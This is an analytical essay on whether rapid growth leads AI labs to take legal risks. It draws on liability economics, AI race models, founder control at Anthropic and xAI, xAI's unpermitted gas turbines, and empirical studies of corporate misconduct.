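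*Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) measured the reputational losses of companies punished by British financial regulators. These cases are unusually easy to interpret because the regulators made a single announcement that included the full penalty. The reputational loss was nearly nine times the fine, so a company fined £10 million would lose almost £90 million in market value on top of the fine. The paper found this loss only when the misconduct had harmed customers or investors, not when it had harmed third parties.

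Pollution mostly harms third parties, and studies of it have found similar results. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that polluters' market value fell by about as much as their legal penalties, so little of the loss could be attributed to reputation. The sample covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, with known fines for 148 of them, according to a summary of the same title by the investment firm Mirova. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis with newer cases and again found no significant reputational loss on average.

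Customers have much more reason to leave a company that cheats them than one that pollutes a river other people depend on. The people who drank water contaminated with DuPont's PFOA could hardly have punished the company by buying fewer nonstick pans. The British study is the stronger evidence because it compares both kinds of harm within one industry, while polluters differ from banks in many other ways. Neither study covers AI companies, but the reasoning carries over to them fairly easily.

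If an AI agent deletes a law firm's files, the firm can cancel its contract and warn other firms. A lab that sells mainly to businesses should therefore worry about lost data, leaked secrets and unreliable answers, even if its contracts rule out damages. But business customers may put almost no pressure on a lab when the harm falls on someone else. If a fraudster uses the same model to empty a pensioner's bank account, the law firm has lost nothing and will probably keep its subscription. The same is true if the lab copies an author's books or criminals use the model to attack a hospital.

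Harm to strangers may also drive away customers. When an agent breaks into a stranger's computers, customers may wonder what it could do to theirs. Rolfes lists damage to business customers' trust among the possible consequences of AI agents going wrong, and says that safety is central to Anthropic's brand. A company that sells itself as the careful choice could lose customers over harm to strangers that a rival with a weaker reputation for safety would survive. But customers can react only to dangers they know about, and an ordinary person using a chatbot may know much less than a large firm's security team.

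Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, makes a similar distinction for frontier AI. He argues that market pressure reinforces the law when a product hurts its users, but does too little about catastrophes that hurt outsiders. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, wants to require labs to insure against such catastrophes. Armour and colleagues, working from the same kind of evidence, argued in a VoxEU column that regulators should instead impose much larger penalties for harm to third parties.

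### Richer companies attract more claims

Growth may raise the chance of a lawsuit as well as the amount a company can lose. American injury lawyers often work for a share of the winnings, so they look for defendants who can pay. Suppose a case would cost a law firm $10 million to bring, has a 20% chance of success and would earn the firm a third of the award. The firm would break even on average only if the defendant could pay an award of at least $150 million. It would turn down the case against a start-up with $50 million, but might take the same case once the start-up had grown.

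Punitive damages also tend to rise with the defendant's wealth, but the US Supreme Court has limited them. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be constitutional, and that a defendant's wealth could not justify an otherwise excessive award.

The evidence that bigger companies pay larger legal penalties is mixed. *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Lott, Karpoff and Rankine, 1999) found no significant relationship between a polluter's size and its legal penalties, which varied so much that the researchers could explain very little of the variation. If penalties for AI harms are as erratic, a growing lab may find it hard to tell how much its legal risk has increased.

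Selling shares to the public also exposes a company to lawsuits from investors. Once listed in the US, it must keep telling them about important risks and lawsuits, and those it misleads can sue if the share price falls. For a false statement in the S-1, the company can be liable even if it made an honest mistake. These claims grow with the company's market value, since a 5% fall costs shareholders $1 billion at a $20 billion company and $50 billion at a $1 trillion company.

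Shareholder suits punish a company more for hiding a danger than for creating one, so a lab can disclose a risk in its filings and then take it anyway. Having to disclose the risk may still help, because someone has to investigate it first and senior managers can no longer say they weren't told. Not all shareholders want more caution. Rolfes wants Anthropic to disclose serious safety incidents, but he also wants to know whether stronger safeguards could slow its releases or limit what it earns from its best models.

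### Is it growth that matters, or only size?

The main objection to this argument is that it concerns how much a company has, not how quickly the company got it. A lab worth $50 billion has $50 billion to lose, whether it took two years or forty to get there.

The best reply is that lawsuits take years, so a company should consider what it will own when it has to pay. For example, two labs might each own $1 billion in assets and face the same 5% chance of owing $20 billion in five years. One expects its assets to double every year, reaching $32 billion by then. It could pay in full, so at a discount rate of 10% the liability costs it about $620 million today on average, and a $200 million precaution against it is well worth buying. The other expects to grow by 5% a year and would have less than $1.3 billion to pay with. Its expected loss is only about $40 million in today's money, so it doesn't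 buy the precaution.

This works only if the managers expect the growth. Suppose the first lab will either reach $32 billion or fail and be worth nothing. Its managers should buy the precaution only if they think the chance of success is at least about one in three. Many founders of young companies would put their chances lower.

Expected growth also raises a company's value today, though it raises the cost of delay along with it. If profits grow at a steady rate g forever and investors want a return of r, the company is worth:

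value = next year's profit ÷ (r − g)

Suppose two companies each make a profit of $1 billion, and investors require a 10% return. If one grows at 2% a year and the other at 8%, the first is worth $12.5 billion and the second $50 billion. The faster-growing company would therefore lose four times as much in a disaster that destroyed it. But if a month of testing delays all profits by a month, the faster-growing company also loses four times as much from the delay, about $400 million compared with $100 million. In both cases the delay costs about 0.8% of the company's value. Regardless of its growth rate, each company should therefore accept the delay if it cuts the chance of ruin by at least 0.8 percentage points.

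If the company could survive the liability, faster growth again favours releasing the product, as in the earlier example of a fixed $5 billion lawsuit. If the precaution costs money but causes no delay, faster growth favours caution when the liability is large enough to threaten the company. Very few lawsuits are large enough to threaten a lab worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so the case for greater caution rests mostly on the fear of bans and losing customers.

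## The case that rivalry, control and unclear law matter more than growth

Fast growth and legal risk-taking may go together without one causing the other. Suppose a lab raises $10 billion to overtake a rival. It spends most of the money on a better model, which sells very well, and in the rush it skips a legal review. It would have skipped the review even if the model had sold badly. But anyone comparing fast-growing labs with slow ones would find that the fast ones took more legal risks, and might wrongly blame their growth.

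Competition between labs, founder control, unclear law, and a belief that AI will soon transform the world could each have this double effect.

### Racing a rival

The best-known model of a race between AI developers is Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the precipice* (2016). As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it, each team has a capability c, which is how fast it could go without precautions. Each team also chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works safely with probability s. If the AI doesn't work safely, there is a disaster and nobody gains anything.

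Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and care only about winning. The runner-up would cut its safety almost to zero, because even a small chance of a safe win is better than losing. The leader can therefore keep only as much safety as its head start allows:

leader's safety = c₁ − c₂

With a head start of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 20%, which means an 80% chance of disaster, and with a head start of 0.05 that chance rises to 95%. Adding teams makes the race closer. If capabilities are spread at random between 0 and 1, the average head start is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. Teams take more care when they mind losing less. If each team valued a rival's safe win at 60% of its own, a leader with a head start of 0.2 could choose a safety level of 50%.

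The original model leaves out liability, but it is easy to add. Suppose a winner that causes a disaster owes ℓ times the value of the prize. Winning is then worth s − (1 − s)ℓ, which is negative if s is below ℓ ÷ (1 + ℓ). The runner-up won't go below that level, so the leader can afford more safety:

leader's safety = (c₁ − c₂) + ℓ ÷ (1 + ℓ), up to a maximum of 1

With the same head start of 0.2, liability equal to a quarter of the prize raises the leader's safety from 20% to 40%, and liability equal to the whole prize raises it to 70%.

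Liability works only if the runner-up can pay. Suppose both teams would owe damages equal to the full value of the prize, but the runner-up doesn't have the money to pay them. The leader would rather lose than win with a safety level below 50%, so the runner-up can win with a safety level of just under 30%. In that case, making a rich lab liable may do little except let a poorer one win.

These formulas don't include revenue growth. But the model has a single prize and a single disaster, while real labs sell competing products side by side and survive most lawsuits. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models something closer to ordinary business, in which two teams share a market in proportion to their speed. A team that skips precautions may be found out and earn nothing that round. If skipping precautions doubles a team's speed, its market share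 against a careful rival rises from half to two thirds. Skipping them then raises its expected earnings if the chance of being found out is below 25%, ignoring the final prize and the cost of the precautions.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence that rivalry affects safety choices. Participants who were behind in a simplified race were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to their opponent's last move. They were only playing a game, whereas lab executives might have to testify in court. Still, if labs behave similarly, the most reckless one may be growing slowly and losing customers to a faster rival.

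A large enough danger may stop a race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms race forever if the risk of a shared disaster is low, but not if it is high. In the model, firms that can hide their capabilities find it harder to hold back together.

The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly (2024), in *AI Has an Uber Problem*, blames the race on investors' money. He argues that Uber and Lyft used billions of dollars of venture capital to sell rides below cost and drive out competitors, then raised prices. They won because they had the most capital, and customers never got to choose among many services. In AI, he says, investors who put billions into a lab expect a hundredfold return, and the lab may be able to deliver it only by crushing its competitors. He cites OpenAI's reported use of copyrighted material from pirate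 sites as an example of the bad behaviour that results.

O'Reilly first published this in March 2024, so the labs' growth in 2025 and 2026 can't explain the copying. But rivalry may not explain it either, since a lab with no competitors would also rather not pay for books. O'Reilly also has a stake in the question, because his company sells technical content and would benefit if AI developers had to pay for the content they use.

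He also points out that when a rich lab settles with copyright owners, smaller rivals may be unable to afford similar terms. Industry-wide liability could therefore help the richest lab, which might then try less hard to avoid it.

### Who can overrule the founders

In most listed companies each share carries one vote, so investors who think the managers are taking too much legal risk can replace the board. They can't do this if the founders hold most of the votes, but those founders can also turn down investors who want a model released before it is safe.

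Anthropic's founders hold a special class of shares with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect a majority of the board, which should help protect the company's safety mission. However, Mowshowitz points out that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. He expects the founders to run the company until enough of them leave and the trust takes over. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

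Elon Musk has even more control over xAI, which his rocket company SpaceX acquired in February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of shares with ten votes each, whose holders elect a majority of the board. The Decoder puts Musk's voting power at 85.1%, although he owns a much smaller part of the company. The directors who might want to stop Musk from taking a legal risk would therefore depend on him for their seats.

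Founder control can make a company more careful or more reckless, depending on the founder. Suppose outside investors would give liability a weight of 1, while one founder would give it 2 and another 0.5. If investors could replace them, both founders would probably have to move towards 1. With secure control, each can keep their own weight, and their companies will behave differently even if they grow equally fast.

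A founder's financial stake matters as well as their votes. Someone with nearly all their wealth in one company has more reason to fear its ruin than a shareholder with stakes in a hundred. But a founder with many votes and few shares bears only a small part of any loss. Research on fraud at venture-backed startups, where founders and investors also compete for control, gives some indirect evidence of what happens when founders win it.

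### Acting before a court has ruled

A lab that launches a product before courts have settled whether it is legal is not necessarily defying the law. It may be unclear how an old law applies to a new product until a judge decides, and US federal courts won't rule on a purely hypothetical dispute. Suppose a lab's lawyers think there is a 30% chance that a feature is illegal, and a ruling would take four years. A lab that gave liability its full weight might still launch the feature if the damages would be modest and it could withdraw the feature later.

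Companies find it harder to wait for the law to become clear once a competitor has launched, as Uber found when Lyft and Sidecar began offering rides with unlicensed drivers. Unclear law and rivalry therefore tend to influence the decision to launch together.

A company can also use unclear law as an excuse. If it wants to go ahead, it can ask the official most likely to agree, or never ask at all. Its good faith is more believable if it asks before acting, describes its plans accurately, and changes them when the answer changes, all of which can be checked without knowing what its managers privately thought.

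### Expecting AI to change the world before the bill arrives

A lab may expect AI to transform the economy within a few years and make any later judgment hardly matter, which would work like a higher discount rate. In the earlier example of a medical feature, $4 million of testing removed a liability due in five years and worth about $5 million today. Suppose the managers think there is a 10% chance each year of a change so great that the lab will never have to pay. The benefit of testing falls to $2.9 million, and the lab ships without it. Even a 5% yearly chance would change the decision.

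The same belief would help a lab grow, since it would justify raising huge sums and building data centres before there were customers for them. A study that compared growth with legal risk-taking could easily miss the belief's effect on both.

Anthropic's S-1 is evidence that at least one lab expects very fast progress. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic presents recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, as the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve this. These statements are about technology and competition, and they don't show that Anthropic expects to escape its lawsuits.

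Expecting transformative AI could also make a lab more careful, because it would have more future profits to lose and its managers may expect the technology to be dangerous. An injunction that could take effect next month would be no easier to ignore, whatever the lab believed about the 2030s.

### xAI's gas turbines

In 2024, xAI began operating a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, powered partly by gas turbines, which emit pollutants that cause smog. *Musk's xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer* (Wittenberg, 2025) reports that the company first applied for permits six months after it started running as many as 35 turbines. In July 2025, the county health department approved 15 turbines.

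xAI had little revenue to protect at the time. The Irish Times' *Musk’s xAI reports $1.46bn quarterly loss* (2026) puts its revenue in the third quarter of 2025 at $107 million. A month's delay would have cost it at most about $36 million in current sales, so those sales can hardly explain the hurry. Expected sales might, because revenue had nearly doubled since the previous quarter.

xAI's defence was that the law did not require permits. Its environmental consultant, quoted by Willison, said that temporary sources of pollution could stay for up to 364 days without one. Officials also said there was such an exemption, according to Fortune (2025), but a lawyer for the company's opponents replied that it did not cover turbines and that the 364 days were over anyway. Floodlight's *A different set of rules* describes the county's position as contrary to longstanding policy at the EPA.

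xAI had a better claim to good faith at its next site, in Southaven, Mississippi, because it contacted the regulator first. On 25 July 2025 it emailed the state's environmental agency that running turbines there without permits was "allowed", according to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), filed by the civil rights organisation that is now suing xAI. Four days later the agency agreed, on condition that the turbines stayed on trailers and left within twelve months. The first three arrived on 1 August, and by early January there were 27.

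The NAACP argues that the state had no power to grant this exemption because federal law treats turbines on trailers as stationary. It also points to the concrete pads under the turbines as a sign that xAI meant to stay. But federal policy was not entirely settled. According to the law firm Clark Hill, the current definition of a mobile engine doesn't include turbines, but the EPA said in January 2026 that they might qualify.

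The NAACP warned xAI in February 2026 that it intended to sue, and sued in April. The US Justice Department tried to have the case dismissed, citing national security. On 19 October the judge let the government join the case but not end it, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026).

On 30 October she also refused xAI's own request to dismiss the case. According to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026), the judge accepted that the state had told xAI its view, but held that the court was not bound by it and that the plant was not a mobile source. The court has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law (Bot Mutiny, *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*, 2026). Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, a case page run by lawyers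 for the NAACP, lists the 30 October ruling as the latest development.

The NAACP is asking for civil penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. xAI was losing about $16 million a day in the third quarter of 2025, so the maximum penalty for one violation would have added less than 1% to its losses. If a court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, the penalties could reach $3.4 million a day, about a fifth of those losses. The NAACP also wants an injunction shutting the turbines down until they have permits. That could be worse for xAI than the penalties, because it could leave the company with too little power to run its expensive chips.

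xAI did take some precautions. By the NAACP's own account, it fitted its smaller turbines with equipment that removes smog-forming gases and most of its larger ones with a water injection system. Its consultants told the state that the last nine turbines would not run until they had these controls. The NAACP says that better controls on the larger turbines could have cut their emissions of nitrogen oxides by about 90%. A company that buys pollution controls but doesn't wait for permits probably minds delay more than expense, which is how the cost-of-delay argument predicts a hurried company will behave. But the reason for the hurry need not have been growth in sales. It could equally have been a race to train better models.

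The unclear-law explanation is fairly convincing for the first months at Southaven, when xAI had the regulator's agreement in writing. It is less convincing for Memphis, where the turbines ran for months before the company applied for permits. It is also weaker after the NAACP's warning in February if, as the plaintiffs' lawyers say in Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution*, xAI responded by adding more turbines.

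### How to tell the explanations apart

If unclear law was the main reason xAI installed turbines without permits, it should stop doing so at new sites now that a judge has rejected its reading of the law, even before it has to pay a penalty. If it continues, and waiting for a permit would still hurt it as much as before, then haste or Musk's own attitude to regulators is a better explanation.

OpenAI's run-rate revenue levelled off in the autumn of 2026 while Anthropic's was still rising, which offers another test. OpenAI should have become more willing to wait if growth leads to legal risk-taking by making delay expensive, and less willing if the fear of falling behind matters more. But Anthropic would also be the more careful of the two if growing companies are cautious because they have more to lose, so this comparison can't separate that explanation from rivalry.

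A delay imposed on every lab at once could separate worry about rivals from worry about lost sales or liability. Suppose a regulator required an extra month of testing before any new model went on sale. Each lab would lose some sales, but none would fall behind the others. A lab that would accept this rule but refuse to do the extra testing alone is probably more worried about its rivals than about lost sales or its own liability. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's S-1 in roughly this way. The company will let outside evaluators work inside it whatever its rivals do, but it will slow frontier development only if the whole industry does. It is easy to support a rule that may never pass, so what Anthropic does if one passes will be better evidence than its support beforehand.

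A change of control within one lab would be better evidence of the effect of control than a comparison of equally fast-growing labs with different people in charge, because there are only a handful of frontier labs and they differ in many other ways. If enough of Anthropic's founders left and the trust took over, the company's growth and its rivals would be much the same the following week, so a sudden change in how it handled legal risk would probably be due to the new people in charge.

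## What research on other companies shows

There are too few frontier labs for a statistical study of how growth affects them, but researchers have compared thousands of other companies. Some have looked at whether companies that grow fast or perform well break more rules. Others have looked at what companies do when their liability suddenly rises or falls.

### Violations that nobody finds

Most of these researchers count the violations that regulators, plaintiffs or journalists have discovered. That number depends on how a company behaves and also on how closely others watch it:

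recorded violations = actual violations × share detected

Suppose two companies each break the same rule 30 times in a year. Inspectors find a third of the violations at the first company and half at the second, so they record 10 violations at the first and 15 at the second. The second company looks 50% worse, although both broke the rule equally often.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimated that only about one in three corporate frauds comes to light in normal times. Their evidence comes from the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, after which its former clients came under much closer scrutiny. If those clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, the extra frauds found among them show how many usually stay hidden. Closer scrutiny misses some frauds too, so the true detection rate may be below a third.

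Growth could make detection more or less likely. A fast-growing company attracts reporters, inspectors and, once it can pay damages, injury lawyers. But inspectors may not know what to look for in a new kind of product, and investors who are making money may not ask many questions.

A count of lawsuits against AI labs would have the same problem. Far more people use ChatGPT than a small rival's chatbot, so OpenAI would probably face more claims even if both companies took equal care.

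### Success, ambition and pay

Mishina, Dykes and colleagues (2010) found in *Why "good" firms do bad things* that large US manufacturers were more likely to act illegally when they performed better than they had aimed to or better than outsiders had expected. The effect of beating outsiders' expectations was stronger for prominent companies. These results are the opposite of what we would expect if valuable companies were more careful because they have more to lose. The sample covered 194 listed manufacturers between 1990 and 1999, according to Crossing Wall Street's *Study*, a summary of the research.

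Mishina and colleagues attribute the result to loss aversion and hubris. An exceptional year is hard to repeat, and managers who hate falling back may break rules to avoid a decline. They may also become so confident that they stop expecting to be caught. Hubris then lowers their estimate of p in the decision rule, the chance of being held liable, even if they care about liability as much as before.

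The finding about prominence could partly reflect detection, since regulators and reporters watch well-known companies more closely. A bigger problem with applying this research to growth is that performance and growth can move in opposite directions. A manufacturer can beat its profit target by closing factories. OpenAI, one of the fastest-growing companies in the world, more than doubled its run-rate revenue in the first nine months of 2026 but performed poorly against the much higher figure investors had first heard.

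Companies may also face the most pressure when they are near a target rather than far above it. *CEO Risk Taking Equity Incentives and Workplace Misconduct* cites a 2017 finding by Caskey and Ozel that companies that just met or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts had higher injury rates than companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that success itself leads to rule-breaking, though workplace injuries are a different outcome from the fraud or price-fixing that a study of corporate crime might cover.

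*CEO Risk Taking Equity Incentives and Workplace Misconduct* tests whether the way a company pays its chief executive affects how it treats workers. Its measure of pay incentives is vega, the amount by which an executive's wealth rises when the share price becomes more volatile. Suppose a chief executive has an option to buy a share for $100, which is also today's price. A gamble equally likely to move the price to $150 or $50 gains shareholders nothing on average. But the option would pay $50 or nothing, so the gamble is worth $25 to the executive.

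The paper covers 1,916 companies from 2000 to 2018, a total of 17,831 firm-years (one company in one year). A rise of one standard deviation in vega was associated with 6.7% more workplace violations and 5.5% higher penalties. The average company had about 0.4 recorded violations a year, so the increase amounts to one extra violation per company every 37 years. The data include only penalties above $5,000, which leaves out minor offences.

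The link may be causal. After a 2005 accounting change made companies count stock options as an expense, they granted fewer options, and workplace violations fell. Other things may have changed around 2005, but the paper also traces the violations to lower safety spending and heavier workloads at companies with high-vega chief executives.

Growth may weaken this incentive. If the share price in the example had risen to $500, a gamble that moved it up or down by $50 would raise or lower the option's value by the same amount, so the executive would gain nothing from it on average. The incentive would return if the board granted new options at the higher price.

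In *Exploring the linkages between firm misconduct and entrepreneurial growth in China*, Wang, Xing and Zhang (2023) examined companies listed on China's domestic stock markets from 2008 to 2019. They found more misconduct among companies that pursued growth through new products and new markets. These companies were more complex to run and under more pressure to perform, which partly explained the link.

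However, bold managers may choose both rapid expansion and legal risk. Wang and colleagues matched companies on measured characteristics, but matching can't remove unmeasured differences in managers' temperament. A company can also adopt a growth strategy and fail to grow.

*Firm Growth and Corporate Social Responsibility* (2026), in the *Journal of Management*, examines the rate of growth directly. It starts from the premise that rapid growth strains a company's money and its managers' time, so leaders have to decide what to neglect. But social responsibility includes much that the law doesn't require, so a company could cancel its charity programme during a hectic year and still obey every rule.

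### Banks that lend too fast

In *Why Does Fast Loan Growth Predict Poor Performance for Banks?* (2016), Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz used data from 1973 to 2014 to sort 664 listed US banks by how much their lending had grown over three years. Over the next three years, shares in the fastest-growing quarter of banks underperformed shares in the slowest-growing quarter by more than 12 percentage points, after adjustment for the returns on comparable shares.

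Banks that increased their lending quickly turned out to have made worse loans than banks that increased it slowly. At first the fast growers were more profitable and set aside less money for bad loans, but three years later they were less profitable and set aside more. Neither recessions nor mergers explained the pattern, and growth in a bank's other assets did not predict poor results.

The fastest-growing banks set aside too little money for bad loans just when they were taking on the most risk. Making a risky loan is legal, so this is evidence about risk in general rather than legal liability in particular. But the money a bank sets aside is much like an estimate of expected liability, because both depend on the chance of a loss and its size.

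Fahlenbrach and colleagues could not fully separate three explanations. Managers may have been too optimistic about their borrowers. They may have rewarded loan officers for growth, and the officers may then have taken risks that their superiors couldn't see. Or the executives may have known about the risks and hidden them to make short-term results look better. Only in the last case would the executives have knowingly accepted the risk, and even then they may not have given it less weight than before.

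In a later summary, Fahlenbrach and colleagues favour optimism as the explanation. Many of the banks grew fast in some periods and slowly in others, so the pattern is unlikely to come from lasting differences in ownership or incentives. If AI labs are similar, a rapidly growing lab may take a legal risk because its managers sincerely underestimate it.

Lax policies could also cause fast growth, rather than result from it. A bank that lends to people other banks turn down will grow faster because it takes more risk. Similarly, a lab that accepts customers its rivals reject will gain revenue from them.

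### Mines when metal prices rise

To show that growth causes risk-taking, researchers need something that makes a company's sales more valuable but is outside the company's control. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) uses world metal prices. A single American mine has little influence over these prices, so careful and careless mines both benefit when prices rise. The paper combines three decades of quarterly prices for 16 metals with records of injuries and government safety inspections at US mines.

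Their model describes a mine that tries to maximize its profit:

profit = p × q − κ × A(q, T, E) − R × E

Here p is the price of the metal (not the chance of liability, as in the decision rule), q is the amount the mine produces, and A is the number of accidents. Each accident costs the mine κ in compensation, insurance, higher wages and bad publicity. Accidents become more common as the mine works faster, and less common with more training, T, or better safety equipment, E. The mine pays R for each unit of equipment.

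A higher metal price has two opposite effects. Miners don't dig during safety training, so training becomes more expensive, and the mine provides less of it and works faster. But the mine also becomes less risky to lend to, which lowers R, and it buys more equipment. The model can't predict which effect is larger.

In the data, the cost of lost production had the stronger effect. When the price of a mine's metal rose by 1%, injuries and illnesses per full-time worker rose by 0.15%. Inspectors found 0.13% more safety violations, and 0.05% more of the kind they blamed on negligence or wilful conduct. Longer hours and less experienced workers did not fully explain the rise in injuries.

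Charles and colleagues then separated the two effects by using the fact that many mines belong to companies that also own mines producing other metals. When the price of a sister mine's metal rises, the parent has more cash to share, but an hour of training at the first mine costs no more than before. In those cases, injuries at the first mine fell.

The mining evidence is the best available support for the cost-of-delay argument, and it also shows the argument's limits. Having more money made mines safer, just as easier access to finance led polluters to pollute less in Xu and Kim's research. But mines became more dangerous when each hour spent on safety meant giving up more valuable production. The model produces this result without any change in managers' attitudes, because κ, the cost of an accident to the mine, stays the same.

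Mines must report injuries every quarter, so the injury figures don't depend on an inspector noticing a broken rule. The effect is modest. If the relationship held over a much wider range, doubling the metal price would raise injury rates by about 11%.

The price changes were also short-lived, which gave mine operators a reason to dig more while prices were high and put off training until later. A lab that expects its sales to keep rising can't wait for a quieter period, so it might respond differently. But Charles and colleagues cite research by Hummels and others in which a lasting rise in export demand also led to more injuries and sickness, so the fact that booms are temporary probably doesn't fully explain the harm.

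### Fraud at startups

Venture-backed startups resemble AI labs more closely than mines do, because they have impatient investors, new technology and founders who often keep control. *Venture Fraud*, by Dyck, Fang and colleagues (2026), collects fraud cases involving 654 US startups that had raised venture capital, which is money from funds that invest in young companies. The frauds are alleged, since an earlier version of the sample included dismissed lawsuits and a few allegations from the press.

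To reduce the detection problem, *Venture Fraud* also compared companies that had just listed on the stock market. Listing forces every company to publish far more information and exposes it to the same lawyers and regulators. In the paper's February version, which drew on 4,094 listings, 8.6% of venture-backed companies faced a shareholder class action that began within two years of listing and was not dismissed, compared with 3.4% of other companies.

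Some of that difference reflects the kinds of companies venture funds choose. After the researchers controlled for industry, year, size and growth before listing, the gap was 4.4 percentage points, or 54% of the average rate in the sample. The latest revision still finds that venture-backed companies are more likely to face fraud charges, but its abstract no longer includes the 54% figure.

The 54% figure is weak evidence about the effects of growth because it compares companies that had grown at similar rates. Something else about venture-backed companies must explain it, possibly pressure from investors to keep growing. In *VC-Backed Startups Commit More Fraud, and Researchers Think They Know Why*, Davis reports that Tim Weiss, who co-wrote a separate report on startup fraud, partly blames people who set unreasonable expectations of high growth.

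Dyck and colleagues put more emphasis on control. In the February version, startups whose founders controlled the board were 88% more likely to commit fraud than those where investors held or shared control. The pattern held when they compared the same company at different times, so the kind of company that lets its founders keep control doesn't fully explain it. Facts about a company's owners, board and contracts predicted fraud 5.6 times as well as facts about the founders, such as their age and education. Detected fraud is still rare, beginning in about 7 of every 10,000 firm-years.

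Startups that first raised money in a hot market were also more likely to commit fraud later. In the paper's February version, the increase was 27% for a one-standard-deviation rise in startup valuations, while Davis reports 19% from the June revision. When investors compete to get into a deal, they check less and accept terms that favour the founders. Hot markets also give startups the money to grow, so fast growth and fraud could occur together without one causing the other.

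Being accused seems to do little harm to founders' careers. Accused founders went on to start about as many new venture-backed companies as similar founders who had not been accused. A founder who can start another company may fear losing a valuable one less than its market value suggests.

But lying to investors is different from hurting users. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Are Non-Financial and Financial Misconduct Related?* (2019) describes financial misconduct as misrepresenting a company's performance to investors, and other misconduct as operational decisions that improve performance, such as putting off maintenance or dumping toxic waste. In the February version of *Venture Fraud*, investors were among the victims in 89% of US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) cases.

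Growth may affect fraud and product safety in opposite ways. A startup whose sales are doubling has much less reason to invent customers than one whose sales have stalled, but it loses more by stopping for a month to test its product. So even if a study of fraud found that fast growth made companies more honest with investors, the same growth could have made their products more dangerous.

The two kinds of misconduct can also share a cause. In 2016, the SEC complained of companies that "grow at a pace that exceeds their control structure". Its example was Marrone Bio Innovations, which it had charged a month earlier. Marrone, which listed in 2013, had projected that its revenue would double in its first year on the stock market, and an executive had subordinates ship the wrong product so that he could book the sales. Weak internal checks could let an unsafe product through just as easily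 as a false invoice. However, the SEC was describing companies it had caught, and companies that grew fast with good controls would not have come to its attention.

Research on founder control and fraud is harder to apply to safety. Investors on a board have an interest in stopping accounting fraud because they lose money from it. They have much less interest in stopping a profitable product that harms other people, so giving them control might not make the product safer.

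### When liability rises or falls

*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) tests whether managers consider liability by examining whether a change in the law affected how much their factories polluted. The change came from *United States v. Bestfoods*, a 1998 Supreme Court ruling that made it harder to hold a parent company responsible for cleaning up pollution left by its subsidiary. Some lower courts had already protected parents in this way, so the ruling changed the law only in parts of the country.

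Akey and Appel found that toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% at plants whose parent companies gained protection from liability, compared with other plants over the same years. The plants did not produce more, but they invested less in pollution controls. Sussman (2019), in a discussion of the paper, puts the fall in production-related activity to reduce pollution at 15% to 17%.

Akey and Appel told a 2019 conference that the increase came mainly from subsidiaries that were less able to pay their debts. The judgment-proof argument predicts this, since a subsidiary that can pay for its own clean-up has a reason to be careful even if its parent is not liable.

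Emissions are also better evidence than violations, because a plant can increase its emissions without breaking any rule. But the ruling reduced liability, and companies may respond more slowly when liability increases. A plant can save money immediately by not maintaining its filters, while installing new ones takes planning and cash.

In *Growing Out of Trouble?*, Gormley and Matsa (2011) studied companies whose risk of being sued had increased. When scientists discover that a chemical causes cancer, companies whose workers have already handled it face a new risk of lawsuits over past exposure. Managers knew how damaging such lawsuits could be because asbestos had led to claims against more than 8,400 companies and bankrupted at least 85. Gormley and Matsa followed 2,209 companies between 1980 and 2006, as scientists identified 121 such chemicals.

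Within a few years, the exposed companies had grown about 10% larger than similar unexposed ones. Nearly all of this growth came from companies at high risk of bankruptcy, which grew 38% to 48% more than comparable companies. Those at low risk did not grow on average. At least half of the growth came from takeovers, often of large, cash-generating businesses in unrelated industries.

A company may grow because it is worried about liability, since a bigger company with more cash is more likely to survive a wave of claims. A researcher who saw only that companies facing large liabilities grew quickly might conclude that growth made them reckless, even though the liability came first.

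Much of this growth seems to have served managers more than shareholders. The companies paid higher prices for takeovers than other buyers did, and their share prices reacted worse to the news. Managers who grew their companies this way were less likely to lose their jobs. At companies where outside shareholders had more influence, managers paid out more cash instead of expanding. That may have been better for shareholders, but it left less money for any workers who later fell ill.

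Companies could not undo the workers' past exposure to the chemicals, which had created the liability, but they could reduce future exposure. *Essays in Corporate Finance*, a doctoral dissertation, used data on individual plants to see whether they did. Financially strong companies cut the number of plants that used a newly identified carcinogen, while weak companies did not, and some of the weak ones increased their use of it. This fits the view that a company takes more care when it has more to lose, although the finding concerns financial strength rather than growth.

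Companies can also respond to liability by changing their insurance. Beatty, Gron and Jorgensen (2005), in *Corporate risk management*, studied manufacturers that had all bought product liability insurance in the early 1980s, before prices jumped in 1985 and 1986. In a survey they cite, 48% of companies paid more than $500,000 for extra cover in 1986, up from less than 10% in the preceding years.

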